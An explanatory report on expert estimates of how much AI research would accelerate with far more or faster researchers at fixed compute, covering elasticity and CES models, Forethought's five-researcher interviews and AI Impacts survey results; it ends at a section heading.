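# Expert estimates of how much AI research would speed up with more or faster researchers and the same compute

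## The question and the quantities behind it

Forecasters have asked artificial intelligence (AI) researchers how much faster AI would progress if the labor of researchers multiplied while their computing power stayed the same. The added labor could come from more people, people who think faster, or AI systems that do the same work. Computing power, or compute, comes from specialized chips in data centers, and researchers need large amounts of it to test their ideas. They usually answer with a speedup, which is the pace of progress with the added labor divided by the pace without it. A speedup of 2 means that two years' worth of progress happens in one.

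The answers matter mainly for forecasting what happens once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems find better algorithms, the algorithms yield more capable AI systems, and progress keeps accelerating without additional chips. Others expect a shortage of compute to stop this loop early. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) ask how much AI progress would accelerate if a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, all worked on it. They write that experts disagree wildly on the answer.

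### What researchers do with compute

An AI researcher starts with an idea for improving a model, such as a change to the network's design or a different mix of training data. She designs an experiment to test it, writes the code, runs it on a cluster of chips, studies the results and decides what to try next. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. One category covers watching training runs for signs of trouble, restoring those that go wrong and keeping the hardware in working order. More or faster researchers can shorten most of these tasks, but not the time the chips take to complete a run.

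Experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas. Training compute produces the finished model, and inference compute runs it, whether for customers or as an automated worker. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10 percent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, rely on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training that year. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of experiments and training, and outsiders have no better data.

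In recent years labor and compute have grown together. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. AI systems able to do research would let research labor grow without more chips. A company can copy software immediately, and each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more copies, whereas more chips require factories, electricity and investment. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, keeps physical compute fixed because new chips are unlikely to be part of the feedback loop over the short periods in which people fear a runaway acceleration. This explains the interest in a case that no company has yet experienced, in which it has far more research labor but only the chips it would have had anyway.

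### What a speedup can refer to

A single project and a whole field may speed up by different factors. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six spent on planning, coding and analysis and four spent waiting for experiments. Infinitely fast labor would cut it to four weeks, a speedup of 2.5. But if every team in the company gained the same labor, they would all submit experiments sooner and queue for the same chips, which could reduce the speedup. Abundant labor could also increase the speedup by helping the company abandon weak projects early and choose better ones. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews held in March 2024, respondents first considered a project of their own and then the overall pace.

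Answers can also concern either all AI progress or only software progress, which is improvement from better algorithms, data and methods rather than from more compute. Data is included because most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The choice between the two measures makes enough difference to explain some apparent disagreements. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year and growth in algorithmic efficiency of about threefold a year. With 4.5 for compute, the product of the two, called effective compute, grows 13.5-fold a year. If software progress doubled its pace, so that efficiency grew ninefold a year, and compute growth stayed the same, effective compute would grow 40.5-fold a year. On the logarithmic scale that forecasters generally use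 for such growth, that is only about 1.4 times the former pace. Two respondents imagining this same future could therefore answer "2" for software progress and "1.4" for all progress.

Research labor can grow through more researchers, faster researchers or better ones. Parallel labor means more researchers working at the same time, each at ordinary speed, and it suffers from duplication. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams that make the same discovery have produced little more than one team would have. A factory, by contrast, can at least double its output when its inputs double. Economists express the loss from duplication as a parallel penalty, an exponent λ below 1. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles their combined contribution.

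Serial speed is how fast each researcher thinks and works. A team that works four times as fast has no new members to coordinate, so the parallel penalty does not apply in the same way. But the team still has to wait for its experiments, and it could now do four times as much work in the time each wait takes.

Quality is harder to measure. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model of AI development, separates coding from research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster coding lets experiments start sooner, while better taste makes each one more informative, which helps most when compute is scarce. Standard growth models ignore this difference. Tadepalli points out that they imply enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of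 OpenAI's original GPT models. Ho and Whitfill ask whether a researcher twice as smart is worth two researchers, and find very little data on it. The mix of skills matters in practice because AI systems may not supply every kind of labor at once. The researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering was easier to automate than generating ideas.

Uplift, the gain people get from the AI tools they use, is a separate measurement. Cunningham and colleagues list self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and of roughly 4 times in Anthropic's documentation of its model Claude Mythos Preview. These gains describe people's output with today's tools at companies whose compute is growing, so they do not directly measure how the pace of the whole field would respond to several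 times as much labor.

### Constant compute and compute on its usual path

"Fixed compute" means that added labor brings no additional computing power for experiments and training. Whitfill and Wu hold the amount of compute constant in their model, as does Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the 2024 interviews, compute instead kept growing at the rate of recent years, whether or not labor was added.

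The choice changes the baseline for the speedup. Today's pace of progress relies on compute that grows every year. In the example above, doubled software progress with training compute frozen would raise effective compute ninefold a year, slower than the ordinary 13.5-fold. A respondent who imagines frozen compute and compares the result with the pace of recent years has mixed the gain from labor with the loss from halting compute growth. The comparison isolates the effect of labor only if compute follows the same path in both cases, whether frozen or growing.

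Even then, the length of the period matters. Suppose a respondent expects ten years' worth of progress to take two years with the added labor. If compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would grow about elevenfold in two years, compared with about 150,000-fold in ten. Software would have to make up the difference. This makes a question about the next decade's worth of progress a harder test of what labor can do than a question about the next year's.

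Automated researchers also need inference compute to run. If it were taken from the compute for experiments, adding researchers would mean running fewer experiments. The 2024 interviewers set this problem aside by giving the AI workers their own compute. In Tadepalli's model, "compute" means only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, so the model does not cover the possibility that a shortage of experiment compute prevents an explosion.

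The number of experiments can change even when the amount of compute stays constant. Forethought argues that doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the number of experiments the same chips can run at a given level of capability. Whitfill and Wu consider the number of near-frontier experiments, which they calculate by dividing research compute by the compute of a full-scale training run. Efficiency gains don't change this ratio, but it falls when training runs grow faster than research compute.

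### Elasticities and the labor limit

Forecasters want to know how the pace of progress would change with different increases in labor, such as tenfold or a hundredfold. Economists describe this kind of relationship with elasticities. The labor elasticity, ε, is the percentage rise in the pace of progress for a one percent rise in labor, with other inputs fixed. An elasticity of 1 means that the pace rises in proportion to labor, and 0 means that labor makes no difference. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) in effect assumes an elasticity of 0, partly for simplicity, by treating experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress.

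The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu give reasons to expect either a high or a low value. Researchers with more time can choose and design their experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them, which lets labor substitute for compute. But ideas eventually need testing in compute-heavy experiments, which more thinking can't replace. When σ is below 1, each input becomes a bottleneck if only the other grows, so there is a labor limit, the highest speedup that unlimited labor could give at fixed compute.

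The simplest formula uses the labor elasticity alone. If labor multiplies by m, then

speedup = m^ε

Suppose, for illustration, that ε is 0.3. If labor grows tenfold, research speeds up by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2. A hundredfold increase gives a speedup of about 4, and a thousandfold increase about 8. Each further tenfold increase roughly doubles the pace again, so the formula sets no upper limit on the speedup.

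The other formula is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. It combines compute C and labor L into research output X:

X = (αC^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute, and ρ measures substitutability on a different scale from σ, with a ρ below 0 corresponding to a σ below 1. If today's compute and labor are both set to 1, today's output is also 1, and the value of X after labor has grown is the speedup, provided that progress is proportional to research output.

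The ceiling follows from the negative exponent. When ρ is −0.2, for example, L^ρ equals 1 divided by L^0.2, which shrinks toward zero as labor grows. Only the compute term then remains in the sum, so X approaches α^(1/ρ) but never exceeds it. With α at 0.5, this limit is 32. As ρ approaches zero, the CES function becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, C^α L^(1−α). For fixed compute, this is the power law again, with ε equal to 1−α and no ceiling.

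The labor limits below are those that Forethought gives for an α of 0.5; the other columns follow from the formula.

| ρ | σ | Speedup with 10 times the labor | Speedup with 1,000 times the labor | Labor limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

Forethought treats α as the less important parameter, but the limit is sensitive to it. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 at a ρ of −0.2 lowers the limit from 32 to about 6. A parallel penalty, λ, also lowers it. Tadepalli applies λ to research output as a whole, as do Whitfill and Wu, so that progress follows X^λ. A λ of 0.5 then reduces a limit of 32 to about 5.7. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the labor elasticity becomes λ(1−α). The elasticity of 0.3 in the invented example could come from a labor weight of 0.5 and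 a λ of 0.6, or from a labor weight of 0.3 and no parallel penalty, and one speedup estimate from a respondent isn't enough to distinguish the two.

Neither formula has much support at the extremes that interest forecasters. Ho and Whitfill object to unbounded growth, arguing that even infinitely many excellent researchers could not produce infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come one after another. Forethought notes that economists usually estimate ρ where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, so using those estimates to calculate the limit for labor requires a very long extrapolation. Answers about modest increases in labor would not settle the limit either. Ten times the labor gives a speedup between 1.8 and 3.2 across the values of ρ in the table, a spread well within the uncertainty of anyone's guess, while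 the limits run from 2 to infinity.

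## Five researchers on 900 times the labor

The most complete published set of answers concerns a 900-fold increase in labor. It comes from interviews held in March 2024 and published on 1 March 2025 by Forethought, a research organization. Forethought credits the study to Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson. They contacted five current or former employees of leading AI companies through their existing professional networks. They promised anonymity, so the published answers are labeled only with the numbers 1 to 5.

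### The scenario and the script

Each respondent had received the thought experiment by email, and the interviewer repeated it at the start. Thirty digital copies replace every person at the respondent's company, and each copy works 30 times as fast as a human. A company with 500 employees would have as much labor as one with 450,000. The copies have the same abilities as the person they replace, and can do anything a worker can do with a computer and the internet, including writing code and papers and talking to colleagues. The scenario increases both parallel labor and serial speed, and a single estimate can't separate their effects. Copies of a mediocre researcher have no better research taste than the original, although each has much more time to think about every decision.

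Compute for experiments and training stays on its usual growth path, and the copies run on separate, additional compute. But the written script has the interviewer mention this extra compute only if a respondent asks. Someone who didn't ask may have assumed that the copies would compete with experiments for chips, and so given a lower estimate. The script also doesn't specify whether the copies improve as AI does. One respondent could reasonably assume that after thirty years' worth of progress the copies would be far more capable than the people they replaced, while another could just as reasonably assume that their abilities stay constant.

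The interviewer first asked each researcher to choose a large past project that had lasted at least a month, preferably one aimed at improving AI capabilities, and to estimate how long it would have taken with the copies. The interviewer then asked what would have kept the project from going even faster, and whether abundant labor could get around each bottleneck. Discussing bottlenecks before asking about the overall pace may have influenced the later answers.

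The interviewer then asked whether the copies could add value in other ways, such as by raising the quality of the project. One respondent expected well-documented code with thorough tests, and perhaps a log of why the team ran each experiment and what it learned. The project speedups don't include these gains, although a good research log could save time on later projects.

For the third question, respondents considered how much AI capabilities would ordinarily improve in the next 3, 10 and 30 years, and estimated how long the same improvement would take with the copies. The question covered all AI progress, including progress from growing compute.

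The interviewer then went through four ways of getting more out of the same compute: running experiments without bugs, designing them better, making them smaller wherever possible, and allocating chips and staff better. Under the script, the interviewer was to give this list during the third question if the respondent brought up compute as a bottleneck, so some researchers probably heard it before they finished estimating the overall pace. The interviewer also asked whether any kind of work could bring massive gains very quickly without hitting a bottleneck, and ended by inviting further thoughts.

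### Estimates of the overall pace

The last column of the table divides the usual time by the time with the copies.

| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | Time needed for future progress with the copies | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years' worth in 2 years; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 1.5; 2–2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8–11, possibly much more | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 20 |
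| 4 | 10 | 3 years' worth in 0.3 years; 10 in 3–4 | 10; 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 year; 10 in 1–2 | 3; 5–10 |

Forethought summarizes the answers as a speedup of 2 to 20 times, which leaves out Researcher 1's estimate of 1.5 for the shortest horizon. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a range of about 1.5 to 20 and an average of about 5. This average is a log-mean, which treats a doubling and a halving as equal steps, so very high answers raise it less than they would an ordinary average. It still depends heavily on Researcher 3. Averaging each researcher's own answers in this way, and then the five results, also gives about 5, but leaving out Researcher 3 lowers that to about 3.7.

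The five answers range from 1.5 to 20, which rules out very little. They cover most of the span from 2 to 32 in the earlier CES table for a thousandfold increase in labor. The respondents stressed that they were highly uncertain, and Researcher 4 said their own estimates had "very wide bars".

The researchers also disagree on whether the speedup would last. Researcher 1 expects it to grow. The first three years' worth of progress would take two years, the next seven would take two to three, and the final twenty would take five to six, so AI would end up progressing at three to four times its usual pace. Researcher 5 also expects an increase, from 3 times the usual pace to between 5 and 10 times. These figures are evidently rough, because Researcher 5 has three years' worth of progress taking one year and ten years' worth taking one to two. At the low end, that leaves no time for the last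 seven.

Researcher 4 expects the opposite. The first three years' worth of progress would take less than four months, and the next seven would take about three years, only around twice as fast as usual. The three researchers who gave figures for both horizons average about 3.6 for both three and ten years' worth of progress, although their individual estimates change a lot between the two, in opposite directions.

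Respondents gave arguments for both patterns, though Forethought does not link them to the numbered estimates. One thought that the copies would first use up the readily available improvements, after which better algorithms would bring diminishing returns unless compute grew in proportion. The speedup would then be large at first and much smaller later, like Researcher 4's. Another expected a paradigm shift within three to ten years, comparable to the discovery of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Such exploratory research depends heavily on ideas, so abundant labor could bring the shift forward. That fits a speedup that grows with the horizon, as would copies that improve along with the AI systems they build. The usual growth of compute would tend to make the speedup shrink with the horizon, because less of that growth fits into the shortened period, so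 Researchers 1 and 5 must expect something else to outweigh this effect.

Researcher 3's answer of sixty years is the hardest to interpret. It is twice the longest horizon in the script, and no one can say what sixty years of progress at the recent pace would consist of. If the supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year for sixty years, it would become about 10^31 times as large. Researcher 3 was probably expressing a belief in a very large speedup more than calculating one.

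Training time is a further check on the high estimates. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that training runs can currently last three months or more. At three months each, one run fits in Researcher 4's 0.3 years, and about twelve consecutive runs fit in Researcher 3's three years. Those twelve runs would have to produce sixty years' worth of progress. Both estimates are still possible, because more efficient training could shorten the runs and researchers can keep improving a finished model without training a new one from scratch. But Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much these workarounds can help.

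Estimates for a single project also varied widely. Researcher 1 thought the project would have gone 50 percent faster, and Researcher 4 thought ten times as fast. Both gave the same estimates for overall progress over the next three years. Researcher 3's conservative estimate was that an eight-month project would take three or four weeks, a speedup of 8 to 11, but they also saw a chance that it would take two to seven days, a speedup of roughly 35 to 120. Their overall speedup of 20 is higher than their conservative figure for the project, even though the shared queue for chips might be expected to make overall speedups lower than those for single projects. In the project question, the copies were already working throughout the company, so respondents may have included the queue in both answers.

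### Experiments as the main bottleneck

Most of the researchers said the main limit on the speedup was the time experiments take to run. One said this limit already applies, because their company had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips and more labor would mostly have made the queue longer. Another listed many improvements the copies could look for in network architecture, data selection, optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model during training) and mixed-precision training, which saves computing time by using less exact numbers for some calculations. The copies could come up with plenty of candidates but would still need compute to find out which ones work.

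Extra labor still helps when experiments have to queue, because someone has to decide which ones to run. Respondents thought the copies would design experiments better, code them faster and analyze the results more thoroughly. They also expected the copies to work without breaks, produce more ideas, set better priorities and supply more and better synthetic data, meaning training data that AI systems generate. All of this would increase what a company learns from each unit of compute. The disagreement between a speedup of 1.5 and one of 20 is therefore mostly about how much current experiments could be improved.

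Coordination was a separate worry. One respondent doubted that more researchers would mean proportionally more research projects, because the work might be hard to divide and the copies might create work for each other, such as code to review. They pointed out that adding engineers to a project can slow it down in real organizations. This parallel penalty applies to the 30-fold increase in numbers but not to the 30-fold increase in speed.

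### Getting more out of the same compute

The researchers disagreed even more about particular efficiency gains than about the overall pace. Speedups in the next table apply only to the experimental part of a project unless the respondent said otherwise. Researchers 1, 3 and 5 gave figures for better allocation that apply to the entire project.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments | Better allocation |
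|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.5–2x | less than from fixing bugs | more than from fixing bugs | about the same as from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 2–5x | 2–4x | 10x | 10–100x |
| 4 | 2–5x | 2–5x | a massive speedup | little effect |
| 5 | 5% | 10–15% | 15–20% | 5% |

Estimates of the speedup from eliminating bugs range from 5 percent to fivefold, and part of the difference may come from what respondents counted as a bug. The term can mean only coding errors, or it can also include cases where a researcher who is confused about a question runs an experiment and realizes only from the results that the question was misguided. One respondent expected a significant gain if every experiment avoided subtle mistakes of this second kind. Coding errors matter most in areas such as reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards by trial and error and the code tends to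 have more bugs. They matter little in the largest experiments, because teams usually find them in smaller runs first.

Respondents disagreed about how much more labor would improve the design of experiments. One respondent's gut reaction was that even nearly optimal design would not be much better than what competent researchers do now. They argued that experimental results are noisy, which limits how well anyone can choose the next experiment, and that past experiments are only a limited guide to future research directions. Others saw more room for improvement, because the copies could read the entire research literature, which no person can do, and could spread ideas quickly through the research community. Another researcher suspected that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than all the others. If so, a company that got better at recognizing those few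 could progress much faster on the same compute.

Apart from differences over definitions, the researchers disagreed most about smaller experiments. Researchers 3 and 4 expected very large gains from them, while Researchers 1 and 5 expected gains of 20 percent at most. The argument for large gains is that small experiments are limited mainly by the time it takes to code them, and the copies would have plenty of that time. A company could then test many more ideas at small scale and save its large runs for the best ones.

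This only works if the small experiments predict what happens at larger scales. One respondent said that generative adversarial networks can fail in small tests and succeed with more compute. One network generates images or other data while a second tries to tell them from real ones. Another example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2, so a company that had tested it only on the small models could have dropped one of the most useful techniques in the field. Choosing the scale of each test carefully would reduce the problem but not remove it. More than two years after the interviews, Chan and colleagues still treat the question as open. They note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and that more work could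 improve these extrapolations, but that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works as frontier models keep growing.

Better allocation of resources could refer to either chips or people, and the answers range from 5 percent to a hundredfold. One respondent who expected a small gain argued that companies already work hard to use their chips well, especially for large experiments. Another, who expected a large gain, considered the whole organization, where some parts pursue work of doubtful value and executives can only take in so much information. A workforce of AI copies might avoid some of these problems, either by assigning many more copies to supervision and coordination or because copies of the same model understand each other more easily. But the same researcher also thought that most progress comes from exceptional experiments, which companies manage to run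 despite these problems. This weakens the case considerably, because better management would mainly improve less important experiments if the most important ones already get their compute.

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that the separate gains, multiplied together, have a log-mean of 14, compared with about 5 for the direct estimates of the overall gain. They attribute the gap to the great uncertainty and the short time respondents had to think. Researcher 3 is the extreme case, with separate gains that multiply to between 400 and 20,000. The gains surely overlap, since a better-designed experiment also has fewer bugs in the wide sense, and a company that has already moved to small experiments has less to gain from allocating its chips better.

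Researcher 5's answers differ in the other direction, since their four gains multiply to only about 1.4 or 1.5, far below their overall speedup of 3 to 10. The gains apply mainly to the experiments and leave out the time that the copies save on everything else, which can explain part of the gap. In the earlier example of a ten-week project with four weeks of waiting, if the copies cut the other six weeks to almost nothing and made the experiments 1.4 times as fast, the project would take less than three weeks, a speedup of about 3.5. That is close to Researcher 5's estimate for the next three years, but not to the higher estimate for ten years.

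Some work needs little compute for experiments. One respondent thought that the copies could find efficient methods for prompting and for scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. The same respondent said that fine-tuning, or giving an existing model some additional training, takes a small fraction of a company's compute and is limited more by a shortage of talent than of chips. With abundant labor, a company could build many more specialized models.

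A more radical proposal was to have most of the copies write training data. They would work together like a bureaucracy, producing better output than any single model could, and the company would train its next models to imitate that output. The new models would form a better bureaucracy, and the process would repeat. However, generating that much text takes an enormous amount of inference compute, which the thought experiment gives the copies without counting it, so an estimate that relies on this proposal does not strictly hold compute fixed.

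### Who answered, and when

Forethought describes its sample as small and biased, and considers it most representative of researchers who expect relatively quick AI progress over the next decade. Later interviews support this concern. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, talked to 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles and were more skeptical of explosive growth. But the bias doesn't necessarily raise estimates of the speedup at fixed compute, because people inside the companies also have direct experience of waiting for chips. The researcher who described the backlog was one of them.

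Several respondents objected to the scenario. They thought a company with this much labor would use it to get more compute, either by designing better chips or by having copies do profitable work and spending the income on hardware. One suggested that the copies could eventually earn enough to buy chip companies. If labor can be turned into compute in these ways, the answers understate how fast AI would progress after full automation, though they can still serve as estimates of the effect of labor alone. Another researcher thought it very unlikely that AI systems would resemble human workers in everything except speed, since they would probably be much better at some tasks and worse at others. The whole company also wouldn't be automated at once, because people would still have to maintain the data centers and meet with outside partners.

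One respondent thought real-world data was a more serious limit than compute in some fields. Progress in robotics depends on data from physical machines, and researchers who use AI for protein folding or controlling fusion reactors need physical measurements to check their results. This data arrives very slowly compared with how fast the copies think. The respondent concluded that the best use of abundant labor might be to build laboratories that return physical results quickly.

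The estimates date from early 2024, when automated researchers were much more hypothetical than they are now. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. At Anthropic, their share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. In March 2024, the "recent pace of progress" was the pace of people who wrote nearly all of their own code. A researcher who answered the same questions today would be comparing the copies with a pace to which AI labor already contributes, so their estimate of the remaining speedup could be smaller even if their view of compute had not changed.

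The research itself has also changed. Chan and colleagues write that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether these succeed. This resembles one respondent's idea of training on the copies' output. It is also a form of reinforcement learning, where the interviewees expected having no bugs to help most. This approach gives abundant labor more to do, but generating the attempts also takes a lot of compute, so it could raise or lower the speedup.

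Researchers still raised compute as a possible constraint in 11 of the 25 later interviews by Field and colleagues. Some saw it as an engineering problem that further scaling could solve, and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth. Concern about compute was more common among Forethought's five researchers, most of whom named experiment time as the main limit, but Forethought had asked them specifically what would hold back a company with 900 times the labor.

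## Surveys on fewer researchers, more compute and automated research

Five interviews are too few to show how common an opinion is among AI researchers. Larger surveys can show this, but only for related questions. In these surveys, researchers have estimated how much a smaller workforce would have slowed progress, what unlimited compute would do, and how likely a large acceleration is once AI systems do the research.

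### Half the researcher effort over the past decade

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked machine learning researchers the same question in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents imagine that over the past decade the field had only half as much researcher effort, for example 500 equally good researchers instead of 1,000. They estimate, as a percentage, how much less progress in AI capabilities there would have been. Similar questions cover the falling cost of computing hardware, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms.

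The 2016 respondents had all published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 people responded, 21 percent of those contacted, and 82 percent worked in academia. Each received only a random part of the survey, so between 59 and 71 people answered each input question, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received 738 responses from researchers who had published at the same two conferences, a response rate of 17 percent. The table gives the median loss of progress for each input.

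| Change over the past decade | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half the effort on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

Researcher effort has the lowest median in both years, and the gap between it and hardware grew from 20 to 35 percentage points. The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that cheaper hardware again had the largest estimated effect, while researcher effort and algorithms had the smallest. They also thought the estimates were similar enough to count against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress. The 2025 journal version, by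 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, still ranks hardware first but omits the remark about the common view and no longer names the inputs with the least effect.

Algorithms tied with hardware for first place in 2016 but ranked near the bottom in 2023. Researcher effort ranked low in all three surveys. The 2016 and 2022 medians imply that half the researchers would have produced well over half of the algorithmic progress, because halving algorithmic progress would have slowed AI progress much more than halving the number of researchers. This is what we would expect from a parallel penalty.

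Individual answers varied widely for every input. In the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues saw many more answers of 0 and 100 percent than they had expected, and they suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question. An answer of 0 percent could be sincere if the respondent thinks that the missing researchers would only have duplicated the work of others or waited for chips. An answer of 100 percent is hard to believe, because it implies that 500 researchers would have achieved nothing where 1,000 achieved a decade of progress. Some people may have given the progress that would remain instead of the progress lost, in which case 100 means no loss. A few extreme answers hardly change a median, but the same mistake would also turn an intended 25 into a 75, and no one would notice that error.

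The hardware question also describes a larger cut than the researcher question. Hardware would have cost four times as much as it really did by the end of the period, but the difference would have grown gradually, reaching only about twice the real cost halfway through. Comparing this scenario with having half as many researchers is therefore rough but not unreasonable.

A more serious problem for this report is that the researcher question doesn't specify compute. Some respondents may have imagined half the researchers sharing all the chips, while others may have imagined half the chips too and so reported a larger loss. The median for funding, which pays for both people and hardware, was ten points higher than the median for researcher effort in both 2016 and 2022. This is consistent with more respondents having imagined losing only researchers, but doesn't prove it.

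### What a halving answer implies

Under the power law introduced earlier, half the labor gives a pace of (1/2)^ε times the original, where ε is the labor elasticity. If respondents expect a fraction d of the progress to disappear, the remaining pace is 1 − d, and solving for the elasticity gives

ε = −log₂(1 − d)

The 2022 median, a loss of 25 percent, implies an elasticity of 0.42, and the 2016 median, a loss of 30 percent, implies 0.51. The next table extends the formula to increases in labor, assuming the elasticity is the same at every level of labor.

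| Loss from half the researchers | Labor elasticity | Speedup with 10 times the labor | Speedup with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 0.42 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 10 | 100 |

Small differences in the answer become large ones after extrapolation. Changing an answer from 25 to 30 percent raises the estimated speedup from a hundredfold increase in researchers by more than half, and few people could justify that distinction from experience. An answer of 0 percent gives an elasticity of zero and an answer of 100 percent gives an infinite one, so a forecaster can't just average the elasticities of all respondents. The 2016 questionnaire offered two example answers, 50 for someone who thinks progress is linear in the number of researchers and 20 for someone who expects a smaller loss, and the median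 answer of 30 lies between them.

The assumption of a constant elasticity is the weakest step. In the earlier CES table, which gives labor and compute equal weights, unlimited labor could only double the pace in some cases, while in another there is no limit. Halving labor reduces progress by 29 to 33 percent in all of these cases, so an answer of 30 percent is consistent with any of them. Like an answer about a modest increase, it measures only how much labor matters near today's mix of labor and compute. The average speedup of about 5 from 900 times the labor in Forethought's interviews corresponds to an elasticity of only 0.24, or a 15 percent loss from halving labor. Diminishing returns to labor would make this elasticity lower than the one implied by answers about halving, but so could the differences between the two groups and the two questions.

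It is also unclear what respondents counted as "progress". In 2016 AI Impacts told them that the concept was imprecise and asked them to use it as they naturally would, so their answers presumably include progress from growing compute. Suppose they measured progress on the logarithmic scale of effective compute and assumed that compute would have grown as usual without the missing researchers. With the growth rates used earlier, 4.5-fold a year for compute and threefold for algorithms, software accounts for about 42 percent of all progress. Losing 25 percent of the total would then mean losing 59 percent of software progress, and the elasticity for software alone would be about 1.3. Half the researchers would have produced less than half the software progress, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. Respondents probably either did not think in these units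 or assumed that compute would shrink along with the workforce. Anyone using the elasticity of 0.42 in a model of software progress should first decide whether it includes progress from compute.

The length of the period also matters. If a smaller field had found fewer easy improvements early in the decade, it would have had more left to find later and would have partly caught up. The total loss over ten years would then be smaller than the immediate slowdown, so the formula would understate how much the pace responds to labor in the short run. But early discoveries also provide tools for later ones, and losing them would make the total loss larger.

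### Unlimited compute

The reverse question is how much faster AI would progress with the same researchers and abundant compute. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They collected 406 email addresses and received 203 responses, 164 of them complete. They asked how much the rate of progress would increase if all researchers had unlimited computing resources, and 51.2 percent of respondents chose 100 percent or more from a scale of possible increases.

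The remaining respondents, nearly half, expected less than a doubling from infinitely many chips. In a CES model, their answers imply that σ is below 1, because otherwise unlimited compute would bring unlimited progress. A σ below 1 also limits the speedup from adding labor alone, but the survey doesn't show what that limit is. If unlimited compute exactly doubles the pace of progress, unlimited labor would multiply it by 2 when ρ is −1 and by about 27,500 when ρ is −0.2, because the second case needs a much smaller weight on compute. Distinguishing between these cases would require asking the same people about unlimited labor.

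Besides removing the wait to run experiments, unlimited compute would also allow enormous training runs, which would improve AI systems even if nobody had a new idea. The answers therefore combine the effects of faster research and larger models. Most people at these conferences in 2018 were also working with much smaller clusters than leading companies now use.

Respondents saw the question on the same page as a chart by OpenAI researchers, in which the compute behind notable AI systems doubled every 3.5 months. Their combined forecast gave this trend more than a 75 percent chance of lasting ten years. Doubling every 3.5 months means growing nearly elevenfold a year, more than twice the recent rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The chart may have encouraged respondents to think of compute as the main source of progress, and the forecast is a reason to be cautious about how well they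 could judge the effects of compute.

### Talent and compute in researchers' own projects

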